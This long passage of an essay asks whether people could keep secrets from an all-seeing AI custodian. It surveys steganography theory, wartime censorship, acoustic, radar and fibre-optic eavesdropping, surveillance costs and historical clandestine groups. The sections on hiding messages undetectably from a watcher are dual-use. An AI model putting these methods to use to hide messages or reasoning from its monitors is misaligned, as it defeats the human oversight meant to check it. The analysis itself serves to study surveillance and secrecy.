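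Two friends who knew each other before the custodian took control might remember a conversation that nobody recorded. Even if the custodian knew part of what they remembered, they could still extract a secret key from it, a process called privacy amplification. In the simplest case, they share ten random letters, of which the custodian knows nine. The sum of all ten, wrapped round at 26, is then a perfectly secret letter, even if the friends don't know which nine the custodian has. Real memories are less random than this, and a superintelligence might guess many of them. The friends also could not create new shared secrets under complete observation, and people born under the custodian would have no such memories.

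## Hiding that a message exists

A note containing only UEFI keeps the word DAWN secret, but anyone who opens it can see that it contains a secret, because friends don't normally send each other random letters. Anderson and Petitcolas (1998), in *On the Limits of Steganography*, point out that enciphered messages between a soldier and a hostile government would look bad for the soldier even if nobody could read them. They also mention a British police force that enciphered its radio traffic and found that criminals reacted to the presence of a signal nearby. A custodian could outlaw enciphered messages, or assign extra drones to anyone who sent one, without learning what UEFI meant.

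Alice and Bob could instead hide their message inside something innocent, such as a letter about the weather. This is called steganography, and the innocent text is the cover.

### Two prisoners and a warden

The standard version of the problem dates from 1983, when the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons imagined Alice and Bob in separate prison cells. They want to plan an escape but can communicate only by letters, all of which the warden reads. If the warden sees any sign of a code, he will put them both in solitary confinement. He knows every method of hiding messages, but not the key that the prisoners share. Alice has to write letters that look innocent but tell Bob what to do.

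According to Anderson and Petitcolas, Simmons invented the prisoners to interest academics in a problem that was classified at the time. The United States and the Soviet Union were considering placing sensors in each other's nuclear facilities to report, for example, how many missiles were there. Each had to make sure that the other's sensors could not also secretly transmit the missiles' locations.

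Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, treats the warden's task as a choice between two explanations of a letter: either Alice wrote it in her ordinary way, or she hid something in it. Let P(x) be the probability that she sends the letter x when she has nothing to hide, and Q(x) the probability when she does. Cachin measures the difference between them by the relative entropy,

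D = Σ P(x) × log₂ (P(x) / Q(x)),

where Σ means adding up the results for every letter x that she might send. D is zero only if P and Q are the same for all of them. In that case, whatever Alice sends was equally likely under both explanations, so reading it cannot help the warden decide between them, even with unlimited computing power. Cachin calls this perfect security, as a counterpart to Shannon's perfect secrecy.

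If D is slightly above zero, the warden can do slightly better than guessing. A warden who never accuses an innocent prisoner will miss a hidden message with probability at least 2^(−D), which is 93% when D is 0.1 bits. Human wardens may have to be that careful to protect the innocent. A custodian could respond to a faint suspicion by watching somebody more closely, so it could tolerate many false alarms.

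### Three bits in a greeting

Suppose Alice has eight ways to open a letter and has always chosen among them by tossing three coins, so that each is equally likely:

| Number | Greeting | Number | Greeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Dear Bob | 4 | Good morning |
| 1 | My dear Bob | 5 | Greetings |
| 2 | Hello Bob | 6 | Dear friend |
| 3 | Hi Bob | 7 | Hello again |

She and Bob have also agreed on eight orders, numbered 0 to 7, and share a list of random key digits from 0 to 7, each for use once. The greeting is

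(message + key) mod 8.

To send order 5 with the key digit 6, Alice adds them to get 11, subtracts 8 and opens with "Hi Bob", which is number 3. Bob subtracts 6 from 3, adds 8 and gets 5. As with a one-time pad, each greeting is equally likely whichever order she sends. Each greeting is also equally likely when she has nothing to send. P and Q are therefore the same and D is zero, so no amount of computing will reveal that the greeting carries three hidden bits.

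Bob has to know which letters contain an order. The easiest solution is to put an order in every letter and let order 0 mean "nothing to report". To spell out a four-letter word instead, the pair need seven greetings, because there are 456,976 possible texts and six greetings have only 262,144 combinations. At one letter a day, each word would take a week.

The proof compares Alice's secret letters with her innocent ones but sets no requirements for the innocent ones. If prisoners routinely exchanged pages of random digits, one-time pad ciphertext would be perfectly hidden among them. Cachin admits that "no warden would allow the prisoners to use one-time pad encryption". Tossing coins before writing "Dear Bob" is less suspicious but still odd, and a custodian could forbid it or ask Alice why she does it.

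### Habits that the writer does not know

Most people choose greetings by habit. Suppose Alice uses only "Dear" and "Hello". She thinks she uses them equally often, but she writes "Dear" 60% of the time. When she starts hiding one bit in each greeting, that proportion falls to 50%. D is about 0.03 bits for one letter and, if her choices are independent, grows in proportion to the number of letters.

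After 100 letters, the warden would expect about 60 "Dears" if she were innocent and 50 if she were not. Chance could easily shift either count by five, so if the warden drew the line at 55, he would be wrong about one time in six. After 1,000 letters, the expected counts are 600 and 500, chance variation is only about 16, and he would be wrong less than one time in a thousand.

The warden can learn the 60% figure from Alice's old letters. A custodian that had watched her since birth would know much more, perhaps that she writes "Hello" when she is cheerful or when Bob has just used it. Cachin's model allows for outside facts such as the news or the weather, and P and Q must then match given those facts. Alice would have to get the proportion right for cheerful days and gloomy days separately, and a superintelligence may understand her moods better than she does.

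Alice can avoid some of this by choosing her greetings out of habit and changing only their order. *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* (2008) describes how to hide information by choosing among covers that are exactly equally likely. If Alice's greetings don't depend on one another, "Dear" followed by "Hello" is exactly as likely as "Hello" followed by "Dear". Von Neumann's method for getting fair flips from a biased coin relies on the same fact. Alice first decides by habit how she would open her next two letters. If the greetings differ, she adds a message bit to a key bit, modulo 2, and uses the result to choose which greeting comes first. This happens with 48% of pairs, so 100 letters carry about 24 bits, and she doesn't need to know that she uses one greeting 60% of the time. But the swap can put a greeting on a letter it doesn't suit, such as a cheerful "Hello" on a letter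 about a funeral.

A writer can also hide a message by rephrasing each sentence until it encodes the right bit. Anderson and Petitcolas imagine a word processor that calculates a secret bit from each sentence and beeps if the bit is wrong, which happens about every other sentence. On paper, Alice could count the letters in each sentence, treat an even number as 0 and an odd number as 1, and add a key bit.

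If her sentences were odd 60% of the time, she could hide each bit in the combined count of several sentences. Anderson and Petitcolas calculate that a 60–40 split shrinks to 52–48 over two sentences and 50.4–49.6 over three. In *Provably Secure Steganography*, Hopper, Langford and von Ahn prove that redrafting can hide messages from a warden with limited computing power, provided each new draft is as natural as the first. They warn that people may not be able to meet that condition. Someone who has to discard a sentence may only tinker with it instead of writing a new one, and roughly half the sentences in the finished letter would be redrafts.

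### The square-root law

If Alice can't imitate her innocent letters exactly, she can hide bits in only a few of them. Suppose she goes back to the crude method, in which each letter with a hidden bit has a 50% chance of starting with "Dear" instead of 60%. Each such letter lowers the expected number of "Dears" by a tenth. If she keeps the total drop to half the standard deviation, a measure of the usual chance variation, a warden who starts out undecided will judge correctly only about 60% of the time, against 50% by guessing. She can then use about this many letters:

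| Letters sent | Standard deviation of the number of "Dears" | Letters that can hide a bit | Share of all letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.9 | 24 | 24% |
| 400 | 9.8 | 49 | 12% |
| 10,000 | 49 | 245 | 2.4% |

Under the square-root law, a hundred times as many letters can hide only ten times as much, because chance variation grows with the square root of the number of letters. Ker proves the law for simple covers made of independent random bits in *Capacity of (Imperfect) Stegosystems* (2010). If the hidden message grows faster than the square root of the cover, some detector eventually becomes as accurate as the warden likes, while if it grows more slowly, every detector eventually becomes almost useless. Experiments with four detection methods in *The square root law of steganographic capacity* (2008) agreed closely with the law.

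At one letter a day, Alice would need 27 years to send 10,000 letters, and 245 bits amount to only 52 characters of one-time pad. She would do better to use many word choices in each letter. If each letter offered 100 choices between two words, all with the same 60–40 habit, she would reach 10,000 choices in 100 days. But the next 100 days would add only about 100 bits, because the custodian keeps the old letters and can test them together with the new ones.

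Bob also has to know which choices matter. Ker shows that the secret key must grow at least in proportion to the hidden message. Picking 24 letters out of 100 at random takes about 76 bits of key, three times the length of the message.

The custodian can also combine evidence from many people's letters. If 100 pairs each hid 24 bits in 100 letters, the custodian would have only weak evidence against any one pair. But the 10,000 letters together would contain about 240 fewer "Dears" than expected, and the standard deviation of that total is 49. A custodian that knew everyone's normal habits could then tell with better than 99% accuracy that somebody was hiding messages, though not who. To stay undetected, each pair in a large group therefore has to hide less than a pair acting alone.

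*Reliable Deniable Communication* (2013) recommends taking the square-root law "with a pinch of salt", since in some models the hidden message can grow in direct proportion to the cover. For example, if Alice's greetings really were independent, pairs of them would carry about 2,400 bits in 10,000 letters instead of 245. But if the custodian noticed a dependence that she had overlooked, the method would be imperfect and the law would apply again. *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers* doubts that anyone will ever build a perfect method for complicated covers such as digital media, because neither the sender nor the warden knows their statistics perfectly. A superintelligent warden would know them better than the sender.

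### Censors who changed the wording

A warden who can alter letters can destroy a hidden message without detecting it. Postal censors in the Second World War both altered letters and searched them for hidden messages. ScienceBlogs' *Hidden messages in a letter, a map and a fashion drawing* (2016) describes a 1939 manual that taught British censors to recognise a wide range of hiding methods. W. Preston Corderman, the chief American postal censor, said it was fairly easy to tell "by the tone of a letter" whether it had a hidden meaning, according to SOFREP's *The War Department's Military Intelligence Division (MID) Censorship School*. His claim is hard to assess because censors seldom learn about the letters that fool them.

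At its peak in September 1942, the American censorship operation had more than 10,000 employees, who opened nearly a million pieces of overseas mail a week. *Return to Sender* (Fiset, 2001) describes how interned foreigners tried to evade the censors by writing on the backs of stamps, or inside envelopes in milk, citrus juice or urine. The censors' laboratory could test only a sample of the mail. Fiset thinks the authorities had more success with special stationery for internees, a glazed and chemically sensitised sheet that folded into its own envelope. It needed no stamp or gummed seam and had room for 24 lines. A custodian that supplied the paper could use the same method, and a shorter letter would also leave the writer fewer choices in which to hide a message.

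Censors also altered mail they had no reason to suspect. Hopper and colleagues report that censors sometimes deleted innocent-looking sentences at random. Anderson and Petitcolas add that censors removed the Xs from love letters and moved the hands of watches in shipments. In the best-known story, a censor changed "father is dead" in a telegram to "father is deceased", and the reply was "is father dead or deceased?" The choice of word had apparently been a signal, and the reply gave the correspondents away. Anderson and Petitcolas cite an earlier work for the story but give no names, date or place, so it is better treated as an anecdote than a documented case.

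Irving (2024), in *Censorship*, writes that British censors reworded telegrams that they considered a minor risk. In late 1944, other officials flagged a telegram from London to Basel because it seemed to contain a coded message about a German town behind Allied lines. They had found a mathematical pattern in the vowels, but a censor had created it by accident while rewording the telegram. Irving cites the file in the British National Archives. The case also shows how easily people looking for codes can mistake an accidental pattern for one.

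Rewording would defeat every method Alice has used so far. If the custodian changed every greeting to "Hello Bob", Bob would subtract his key digits from 2 each time and get a random series of orders, seven out of eight of them wrong. If it also paraphrased every sentence, it would remove anything hidden in word choice or letter counts. John Pryor, a British prisoner of war in Germany, used a code based on the first letters of words, and his letters passed the German censors, his son told KCUR (2013). A censor who paraphrased them would have destroyed the hidden text without knowing it was there. Human censors had neither the time to do this to every letter nor the skill to imitate the writer's hand, but a custodian would have both.

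A shared key helps against a warden who can make only a few changes. Alice can use it to choose where the hidden bits go, and Anderson and Petitcolas explain that the warden must then make changes at random. These changes reduce how much she can send but need not stop her. But Craver, Li and Yu find in *Protocols for data hiding in pseudo-random state* that people without a shared key generally can't agree on one through a hidden channel if the warden can alter even a small fraction of the bits, because most of their transmissions have one or two bits whose alteration ruins the attempt. Both results assume some limit on the warden's changes. Anderson and Petitcolas suggest that excessive interference might violate a prisoner's human rights, but a custodian with all decisive power need not accept that limit.

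### What gets through when only the meaning does

A chess move has no synonym, so a censor can't reword it. In 1943, American and Canadian censors began targeting chess games played by post. They blotted out the board on American servicemen's cards, so the game couldn't continue, according to Vice's *The Spy Who Checkmated Me*. Vice found little information about what the censors were looking for, but it retells a 1918 magazine story in which a chess problem showed the positions of French reserve troops on a map divided into 64 squares.

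A player could hide a message by choosing between two equally good moves. With one choice per move, a 40-move game would carry 40 bits, or about eight pad letters. But Craver and colleagues note that messages hidden in a player's choices are undetectable only if the player already chose at random. A custodian that knew the player's style could probably tell which of two good moves the player would normally prefer.

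Ordinary letters can also carry secrets in their subject matter. In a 1917 statement in Papers Past's *Spies' Cable Codes*, the British newspaper owner Lord Northcliffe recalled a spy and an accomplice who posed as travelling salesmen of Dutch cigars. In their cables, each brand stood for a kind of ship. A censor could reword such an order without destroying the code unless the brands were changed, and changing them would ruin a genuine cigar merchant's order.

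The spies could invent their orders because the censors did not know what cigars they were selling. A custodian with drones would know what had happened to Alice, so she would have to tell the truth. She could still send a message by choosing which of the day's events to mention, and choosing one of eight equally likely events would carry three bits. But people usually mention important events first, so a letter that described the soup and left out the birth of a grandchild would attract attention.

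Alternatively, she could make what she writes true. If she had always picked her dinner by lot from eight dishes, she could let (message + key) mod 8 decide what to cook, and then tell Bob what she ate. The custodian could check her kitchen and reword her letter without changing the hidden message. To block it, the custodian would have to cut the sentence or lie about the dish. Alice could let Bob detect such a lie by sending an authentication tag, but even a tag from 0 to 100 would take three more dinners.

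If Alice and Bob agree on eight instructions in advance, Alice can tell Bob which one to carry out through her choice of a single dinner. Sending a new 40-letter plan would take 63 dinners, so she would have to choose her dinners according to the key for two months before Bob could read the whole plan.

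## Watching people instead of messages

If Alice works out on paper which dinner to cook, a camera above the table records both her message and the key, so the custodian doesn't need to break the cipher. Shannon's proof limits only what a watcher can learn from the ciphertext.

An ordinary camera can capture a page of handwriting clearly enough to read. Handwritten letters are about 5 mm high, and ten pixels of height are enough to tell most of them apart, so each pixel can cover half a millimetre. At that resolution, a camera 4,000 pixels wide, which is common in phones, can cover a desk two metres wide. The wave nature of light limits how much detail a lens can resolve, but with a clear view, a lens 13 cm wide could capture legible handwriting from 100 metres away.

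Working under a blanket blocks the cameras outside it, but writing also makes noise and moves the hand, and speech shakes nearby objects. Researchers have used each of these signals to eavesdrop. Most of them assumed a spy who could not get into the room, so a custodian with drones inside the room would face fewer obstacles.

### Recovering what people write

The sound of typing can reveal the text. Okada, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Transforming Keystroke Noise to Text*, recovered English emails from recordings of four laptops without first learning how any of the keyboards sounded. Their program groups keystrokes that sound alike, and a language model uses context to infer which letter each group probably stands for. The program then uses the most likely answers to improve its estimates and repeats the process fifty times.

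This is much like breaking a cipher that replaces each letter with a fixed symbol. The unicity distance of such a cipher is about 28 letters, but the program needs more because the same key sounds slightly different each time. On a scale where 1 is a perfect copy, its average score was 0.44 after 100 keystrokes, 0.94 after 150 and 0.98 after 200. With a contact microphone on the other side of a wall, it usually reached about 0.9 within 250 keystrokes, but a recording of background chatter at 50 decibels cut that score to about 0.3 or less. A person also had to correct wrongly detected keystrokes and pick out one press of the space bar by ear.

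The method relies on the text being English, so it can't recover a page of random key letters. A watcher who already knows how each key sounds could recover them. Maurya (2026), in *Domain-Invariant and Language-Model-Assisted Acoustic Side-Channel Attacks on Keyboards*, recorded 53 people typing on 37 laptop keyboards. Strong existing models lost about forty percentage points of accuracy on keyboards they hadn't been trained on. A method that separates the sound of the key from that of the keyboard cut the loss to under eighteen points. A custodian that had made the keyboard could avoid the problem of an unfamiliar keyboard altogether.

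A hand cipher needs only a pencil, but even handwriting can make enough sound to reveal some of the words. The survey *Short-Range Audio Channels Security* (2020) describes an experiment that recovered about 60% of handwritten words from a phone recording of the pen.

*RadSee* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) got better results through a wall, using a radar that cost about $500. Its radio waves are about five centimetres long and pass through lightweight walls. When the writer's hand moves by one millimetre, the returning wave shifts by about 14 degrees of its cycle, and each letter produces its own pattern of shifts. A neural network trained on 18 people, who each wrote 62 characters 60 times, identified 75% of the random characters written by 12 other people. When people copied a news article, it got about half the words right, and automatic spelling correction raised that to 87%.

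The radar worked equally well through plasterboard, vinyl and wood, but accuracy fell to 24% through brick and to zero through concrete or a metal door. The writers faced the radar, and pointing it 30 degrees off target reduced accuracy to about 55%. Someone sitting with their back to it would block much of the signal.

The custodian can't use spelling to correct random key letters, but enciphering by hand gives it another check. If a person writes out both the message and the key, the custodian can subtract the key from the intercepted ciphertext to get a second reading of the message. If the radar reads each letter correctly 75% of the time and its errors are independent, at least one of the two readings will be right for 94% of the letters, and the context will usually show which one.

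### Recovering what people say

If two people avoided paper by reading a key aloud in a room without microphones, their voices would still make everything in the room vibrate slightly.

In *Who Speaks What from Afar*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) put a radar outside a soundproof room with a double-glazed window and aimed it at three sheets of tinfoil on a table inside. A voice shakes each sheet differently depending on where the speaker sits, which let the researchers tell three volunteers apart 99% of the time. They also played recordings of spoken digits through a loudspeaker, and a program identified 85% of them. A watcher with that accuracy would get most of a key read aloud as digits. The signals weakened with distance, and beyond 2.5 metres some objects no longer vibrated enough to improve the recording. Han, Huang and colleagues (2025) used another radar to reconstruct speech through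 walls, also played from a loudspeaker.

Light can pick up the same vibrations. In *Hearing the Room Through the Shape of the Drum*, Bagon, Kichler and Sheinin (2026) shone a grid of 100 laser dots on everyday objects, such as a binder and a picture frame, and usually filmed them at 22,000 frames a second. The grainy pattern in each dot shifts as the surface tilts. Stiff objects ring at their own frequencies, so the researchers worked out each object's natural vibrations and corrected for them. They recovered music from a loudspeaker 1.5 metres away, although the highest notes came through weakly. The camera was only about 50 cm from the object, and anyone in the room could have noticed the laser.

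A telephone or internet cable would attract less attention. *Hiding an Ear in Plain Sight* (2026) describes how to turn the optical fibre in such a cable into a microphone. Sound strains the fibre slightly, which changes the light travelling through it. Fibre alone is not sensitive enough, so the researchers amplified the vibrations with a device made of fibre wound around a 65 mm cylinder, according to SOFX's *Fiber optic lines can record nearby speech and evade bug detectors*. CyberInsider's *Standard fiber optic cables can be turned into remote microphones* reports that the device can pass for a junction box and that the system recovered more than 80% of what people said within two metres. Ultrasonic jammers, which people use to block hidden microphones, did not stop it. SOFX also describes a separate experiment in which another team recovered intelligible speech from coiled cable up to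 five metres from the speaker.

These experiments used music, recordings or ordinary speech. A whisper has perhaps a tenth of the sound pressure of normal conversation, so two people whispering with their heads together might defeat all of these methods, though a microphone on a drone beside them would be much harder to defeat.

### Following bodies and decoding brains

A custodian may be able to tell that two people have met without hearing them. Zhang and colleagues list several earlier radars that traced the outlines of moving bodies through walls, including one that detected interactions between two people. A radar measures distance to within c/2B, where c is the speed of light and B is the radar's bandwidth. For the handwriting radar, which has a bandwidth of 1.1 GHz, that is about 14 cm. This would show that two people stood within arm's reach, but not that one handed the other a page.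 The custodian could send a drone to look.

A similar radar can track eye movements. *RadEye* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) detected with 90% accuracy whether someone's eyes had turned up, down, left or right. Regular side-to-side movements might suggest that a person was reading, but would not reveal the words.

Decoding language from the brain could let the custodian read a message before anyone wrote it down. In 2023, researchers at the University of Texas at Austin had three people listen to stories in an MRI scanner for about 16 hours each. A program trained on the scans could then produce the gist of new stories they heard or imagined. It did not work on anyone else, and the subjects could defeat it by thinking about something else. A team at Meta reported in 2025 that it had decoded sentences from the magnetic fields around people's heads as they typed, but about a third of the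 characters were wrong on average, and the scanner works only in a shielded room.

Implants give clearer signals. In 2025, a Stanford-led team decoded sentences that people with paralysis silently imagined saying, with up to 74% accuracy. When the participants counted shapes on a screen, the implants also picked up numbers, although nobody had asked the participants to say them. Someone who adds key numbers in their head might produce similar signals.

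Doing this from across a room would be far harder. Even at the scalp, the brain's magnetic field is hundreds of millions of times weaker than the Earth's, and it fades quickly with distance. A custodian might have to put a sensor on or inside each person's head, which it would have the power to do.

### Watching eight billion people

One megabit a second is enough for modest video and sound. Recording 8 billion people at that rate would produce a petabyte (a million gigabytes) every second, or 86 exabytes (86 billion gigabytes) a day. The world's storage devices can probably hold between 10,000 and 20,000 exabytes in total, so the recordings would fill them in four to eight months. A year of recordings of one person would take up only about 4 terabytes, which fits on one hard disk.

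The custodian could discard most of this and keep text notes. A megabyte holds about 170,000 words, and storing a megabyte of notes a day on every person would take about 3 exabytes a year, a tiny part of existing storage. The drones could save detailed pictures only when somebody picked up a pencil.

Interpreting the recordings takes more resources than storing them. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), an essay by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that an institution with loyal AIs and no serious rivals would have the resources for one AI to watch each person all the time. The AIs would do all the essential work, so people could not harm the institution by refusing to cooperate and would have to do something actively harmful, which a watcher of roughly human ability would very probably notice. The watchers would sometimes make mistakes, but a serious plot needs many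 steps, and the institution could learn from every mistake it discovered.

The essay bases its cost estimate on eight Nvidia A100 chips, which together rented for about $10 an hour in 2022 and, by its estimate, can do at least roughly as much computing as a human brain. According to the essay, the price of computing has historically fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade. Nvidia's newer H100 does about three times the work of an A100, and by 2025 it rented for roughly $2 to $3 an hour, so the same computing cost $5 to $8 an hour.

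The philosopher Nick Bostrom has imagined a system that would need far less computing. Everyone would wear a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in several directions. Software would classify what the wearer was doing and send only suspicious scenes to human officers, who could ask for a better view or dispatch a drone. If the tag cost about $140 per person a year, Bostrom says, monitoring everyone would take less than 1% of world output. He told Cherwell, Oxford's student newspaper, that his paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance". He argues that the world would need something like it to survive certain inventions, such as an easy way for anyone to destroy a city.

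The table compares these costs, taking world output as about $115 trillion a year:

| How each person is watched | Cost per person per year | Cost for 8 billion people | Compared with world output |
|---|---|---|---|
| One AI, 2022 price | $87,600 | $701 trillion | 6 times |
| One AI, 2025 price | $44,000 to $70,000 | $350 to $560 trillion | 3 to 5 times |
| One AI, 2022 price divided by 6 | $14,600 | $117 trillion | About the same |
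| One AI, 2022 price divided by 300 | $292 | $2.3 trillion | 2% |
| Freedom tag at Bostrom's figure | $140 | $1.1 trillion | 1% |

One AI per person is therefore far too expensive today, and still would be after a decade of slow price falls. Forethought's argument depends on advanced AI making computing much cheaper, the world much richer, or both, and it expects both. There are also too few chips. At the start of 2026, the world's AI chips were equivalent to very roughly 15 million H100s, enough for about six million watchers, or one for every 1,300 people. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had one full-time employee for about every 180 people.

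A custodian with the resources of the solar system would not have this difficulty. A server with eight A100s draws up to 6.5 kilowatts, so 8 billion of them would need about 50 terawatts. That is two and a half times humanity's current power use but only about a seventh of a trillionth of the Sun's output, which is consistent with Christiano's guess of less than a trillionth.

The freedom tag saves computing by having people review the suspicious scenes, but false alarms could overwhelm them. Eight billion people live through about 11.5 trillion minutes a day. If the software raised one false alarm for every million of those minutes, officers would have 11.5 million cases a day. At ten minutes each, reviewing them would take about 240,000 people working eight hours a day. A custodian could give the same work to AIs, which could also recognise a hand cipher more reliably than a tired officer.

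### Secrets held in memory

If the custodian sees every die, page and whisper, two people can't create a new shared secret. Any key they share must date from before the watching began. They must also have memorized it, because the custodian would see any page they took out to read.

The harder it is for the custodian to guess what two old friends remember, the more secret key they have. Suppose they can think of 100 details that nobody recorded, such as which song was playing when their car broke down. They can mention the breakdown openly without naming the song. If each detail has eight possible answers that seem equally likely to the custodian, it gives them three bits of key, for a total of 300.

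Friends also misremember. If they disagree about one answer in ten, they have to reveal about 75 bits to find and correct the differences. That leaves 225 bits, or 48 pad letters. If the custodian can guess half the answers correctly, about 165 bits remain, or 35 letters. If it can guess nine out of ten, it knows Alice's memories as well as Bob does, and this method gives them no key.

A couple married for forty years might have ten times as many memories to use. But these figures assume that the friends can correct their errors and combine the answers efficiently, which normally takes a computer or a lot of paper. They could manage only simple rules in their heads, such as adding several answers modulo 8, and would end up with a shorter key.

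People who anticipated the custodian's arrival could memorise random letters instead. At ten letters a day, a 250-letter page would take 25 days, and they would have to keep rehearsing it afterwards. A song or poem is easier to remember, but the custodian would know it too.

A person can encipher with a memorised one-time pad by doing the sums mentally and writing down only the results. No sum affects the next one, so with practice they could turn DAWN into UEFI in about a minute, but they would soon run out of memorised key. Solitaire and ElsieFour have keys short enough for most people to memorise, but most people couldn't run either cipher in their heads, because they would have to keep track of 54 cards or 36 tiles that move after every letter.

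The friends could make their key last longer by hiding agreed orders in Alice's greetings. Each order uses only three bits of the key, so their 225 bits would be enough for 75 letters, and the sum is easy to do in their heads.

A custodian that could decode silent speech would learn the key as Alice recalled it, and the order as she thought of it. A key might be safer while nobody was thinking about it, because the brain experiments decoded what people were hearing, imagining or typing, and did not search their memories for facts. But the custodian could mention the broken-down car and see which song came to mind. Nobody can burn a memorised key like a written one, so the custodian could also use it to decipher any old messages it had stored.

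Even without reading minds, the custodian might notice the effort of enciphering a message. People's pupils widen when they do mental arithmetic, which writing an ordinary letter rarely requires. Widened pupils would not reveal the order, but they would give the custodian a reason to watch Alice more closely or question her.

### Gaps in the watching

No system of sensors works all the time. Suppose three drones watch each person and each drone is out of action a thousandth of the time. If they fail independently, all three will be out of action a billionth of the time, so about eight people in the world will be unwatched at any moment. Two friends will almost never be unwatched together. But a solar storm, a software fault or a fire could disable every drone in an area at once, leaving people in the same room unwatched together.

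Even in five minutes without the drones, two people could shuffle a pack of cards thoroughly and both learn its order, which would give them about 226 bits, or 48 pad letters. They would have to memorise the order on the spot, because they could not look at a written copy unseen once the drones returned. Competitors in memory contests can do this in under a minute, but most people can't. The two would also have to be sure that the drones had really failed, because the custodian could stage a failure to see who took advantage of it.

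Thick concrete walls would stop the handwriting radar, but not a drone that had followed the pair inside. Such a drone could be very hard to find, because the smallest camera chips on sale are about half a millimetre across. A chip with 200 by 200 pixels can read only about 10 cm of a page at a time, and it needs power and a way to deliver its pictures. A metal room would block transmission, but the drone could store the pictures and leave when the door opened.

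The custodian might also choose to watch less. Forethought thinks one AI per person is much more than a secure institution would need, since the institution could guard a few dangerous capabilities instead. An AI that kept people alive because it cared about their welfare might also care about their privacy. If it kept them alive for their independent thinking, constant surveillance might make them too cautious to be useful, though the AI could avoid this by watching them secretly.

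The custodian could compromise by checking acts at random. Checking one act in a hundred would cut the cost of an AI for each person from $87,600 a year to $876. A group that sent a hundred messages would still very probably be caught. But two people who made a pad, shared it and used it for a single message would perform only five such acts and would escape notice 95% of the time.

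## What secret groups under close watch achieved and how they were caught

Two people who use a pad once might evade a custodian that checks acts at random, but most plans need more people and more messages. Police forces and armies have hunted secret groups for centuries, and several well-documented groups used ciphers or codes. In the cases below, the watchers never found the group by codebreaking.

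### Operation Vula and the pages nobody destroyed

By the 1980s the leaders of the African National Congress (ANC), the banned movement against apartheid, were in exile in Zambia and had poor links to members inside South Africa. The South African security police tapped telephones, ran informers and tortured prisoners. ANC agents had enciphered messages by hand with one-time pads, but this was so slow that the movement switched to a computer version, according to Rijmenants (2016). Tim Jenkin, an exile in London who had escaped from a Pretoria prison, designed it.

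Jenkin explains his method in BBC Radio 4's *Operation Vula* (2002). An agent typed a message into a computer, which enciphered it and turned the result into sounds. The agent recorded the sounds on a small tape recorder and played them over a public telephone to an answering machine in London. Jenkin deciphered the message there, enciphered it again and sent it on to Zambia.

The system went into use in 1988, when the ANC began smuggling senior members back into the country under an operation called Vula. Its commander, Mac Maharaj, first tried to call from a deserted university campus at midnight. He soon realised this was the worst choice, because security guards would notice a man alone at a payphone at that hour. He began calling from hotel rooms and the Durban beachfront instead. The agents ordered weapons, which arrived in cars with false petrol tanks, and carried notes between Nelson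 Mandela in prison and the ANC leadership. The government believed it was negotiating with Mandela alone, but he was discussing his answers with colleagues abroad.

In July 1990 the police seized two Vula agents, Charles Ndaba and Mbuso Shabalala, and later murdered them. The BBC programme describes the arrests as chance. *Technically Subversive* (Toupin, 2020), a thesis based on interviews with the participants, mentions an unproven belief that Ndaba was an informer. The police found unenciphered computer disks. Within days they had arrested another commander in Durban and found more than 4,000 pages of messages and other papers, most of them in one safe house. Jenkin's manual had told agents to delete every file as soon as they no longer needed it. A colleague also reported that one agent habitually carried the program disk and the files around with her.

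Vula therefore failed at the endpoints, where the messages were readable. By then it had run for nearly two years, partly because it had people inside the police. A message from June 1989 mentions two such sources. It also warns that the police had found one of Vula's places and were filming everyone who came and went, but had misidentified the man in charge, so Vula still had time to get him away. The negotiations continued after the discovery, the state dropped its charges against Maharaj, and the police never found most of the weapons.

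### Following the messenger

All of Vula's messages passed through one flat in London. Anyone with a complete record of calls from South African payphones might have identified the flat's number without deciphering any messages. This is traffic analysis, which means learning from who communicates with whom, when and how much. It works especially well against groups in which each member writes only to the organiser in order to use fewer pads, because a list of who wrote to whom then identifies the organiser.

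Bernardo Provenzano, who led the Sicilian Mafia from the mid-1990s, tried to leave no such record. He avoided telephones and typed his orders on slips of paper, which he folded small and sealed with tape. *In the Name of the Godfather* (Merlino, 2013) reports that each slip identified its recipient only by a number from 1 to 168, and that chosen messengers passed the slips from hand to hand. For a time he also hid some names by replacing each letter with a number. Merlino gives 5 for A and 4 for B, while press reports gave a simpler rule that added three to each letter's place in the alphabet. Anyone with a few lines of text could break either cipher.

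The police found Provenzano without it. From 1994 an informer, Luigi Ilardo, gave copies of Provenzano's notes to an officer of the Carabinieri, Italy's military police. Much later, an arrested associate told magistrates about Provenzano's recent movements, including a trip to Marseille for an operation (Polizia di Stato, 2006). Investigators then followed the couriers. In April 2006 they tracked a package of laundry from the family home in Corleone to a farmhouse a couple of miles away, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Luck Finally Runs Out for Italy’s Boss of Bosses*. Reuters reported that surveillance cameras showed the door open slightly and a hand reach out for the package, and the police went in.

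After Provenzano's arrest, investigators found an archive of notes he had kept in the farmhouse. The code was weak enough that they could work out whom the numbers stood for and arrest several of his correspondents. A one-time pad would have protected those men only if he had also burned the plaintext, and it would not have protected Provenzano himself.

The Los Angeles Times attributes Provenzano's 43 years on the run to corrupt officials and the Mafia's code of silence, and Merlino mentions two police raids that Provenzano escaped after tip-offs. His evasion of capture is therefore better evidence about Sicilian policing than about the security of handwritten or typed notes.

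Osama bin Laden, the leader of al-Qaeda, took even more care. He allowed no phones or computers near him, according to HeraldNet's *One unwary phone call led U.S. to bin Laden doorstep*, and relied on a courier whom American intelligence at first knew only by an alias. It took them years to learn his real name. The courier then spoke on the phone with a friend whose calls the Americans were monitoring, which gave them his number. The courier and others drove about 90 minutes from bin Laden's house before putting the battery in a phone, the Deccan Herald reported, but investigators still traced him to the compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan.

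The precautions there themselves attracted attention. *Minutes and Years*, the CIA's account of the operation, lists high walls topped with barbed wire, opaque windows, no apparent telephone or internet connection, and residents who burned their rubbish instead of having it collected. The two registered owners had no visible income that could have paid for such a house. Most large houses in the area had a telephone line, so the lack of one was useful information.

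Letters from the house show that bin Laden was still giving al-Qaeda orders, so the courier system had worked as a means of command. But running it had exhausted the courier and his brother, who had sheltered bin Laden for eight years and had long been asking to stop. He agreed that others would take over from September 2011, but American forces killed him in May of that year.

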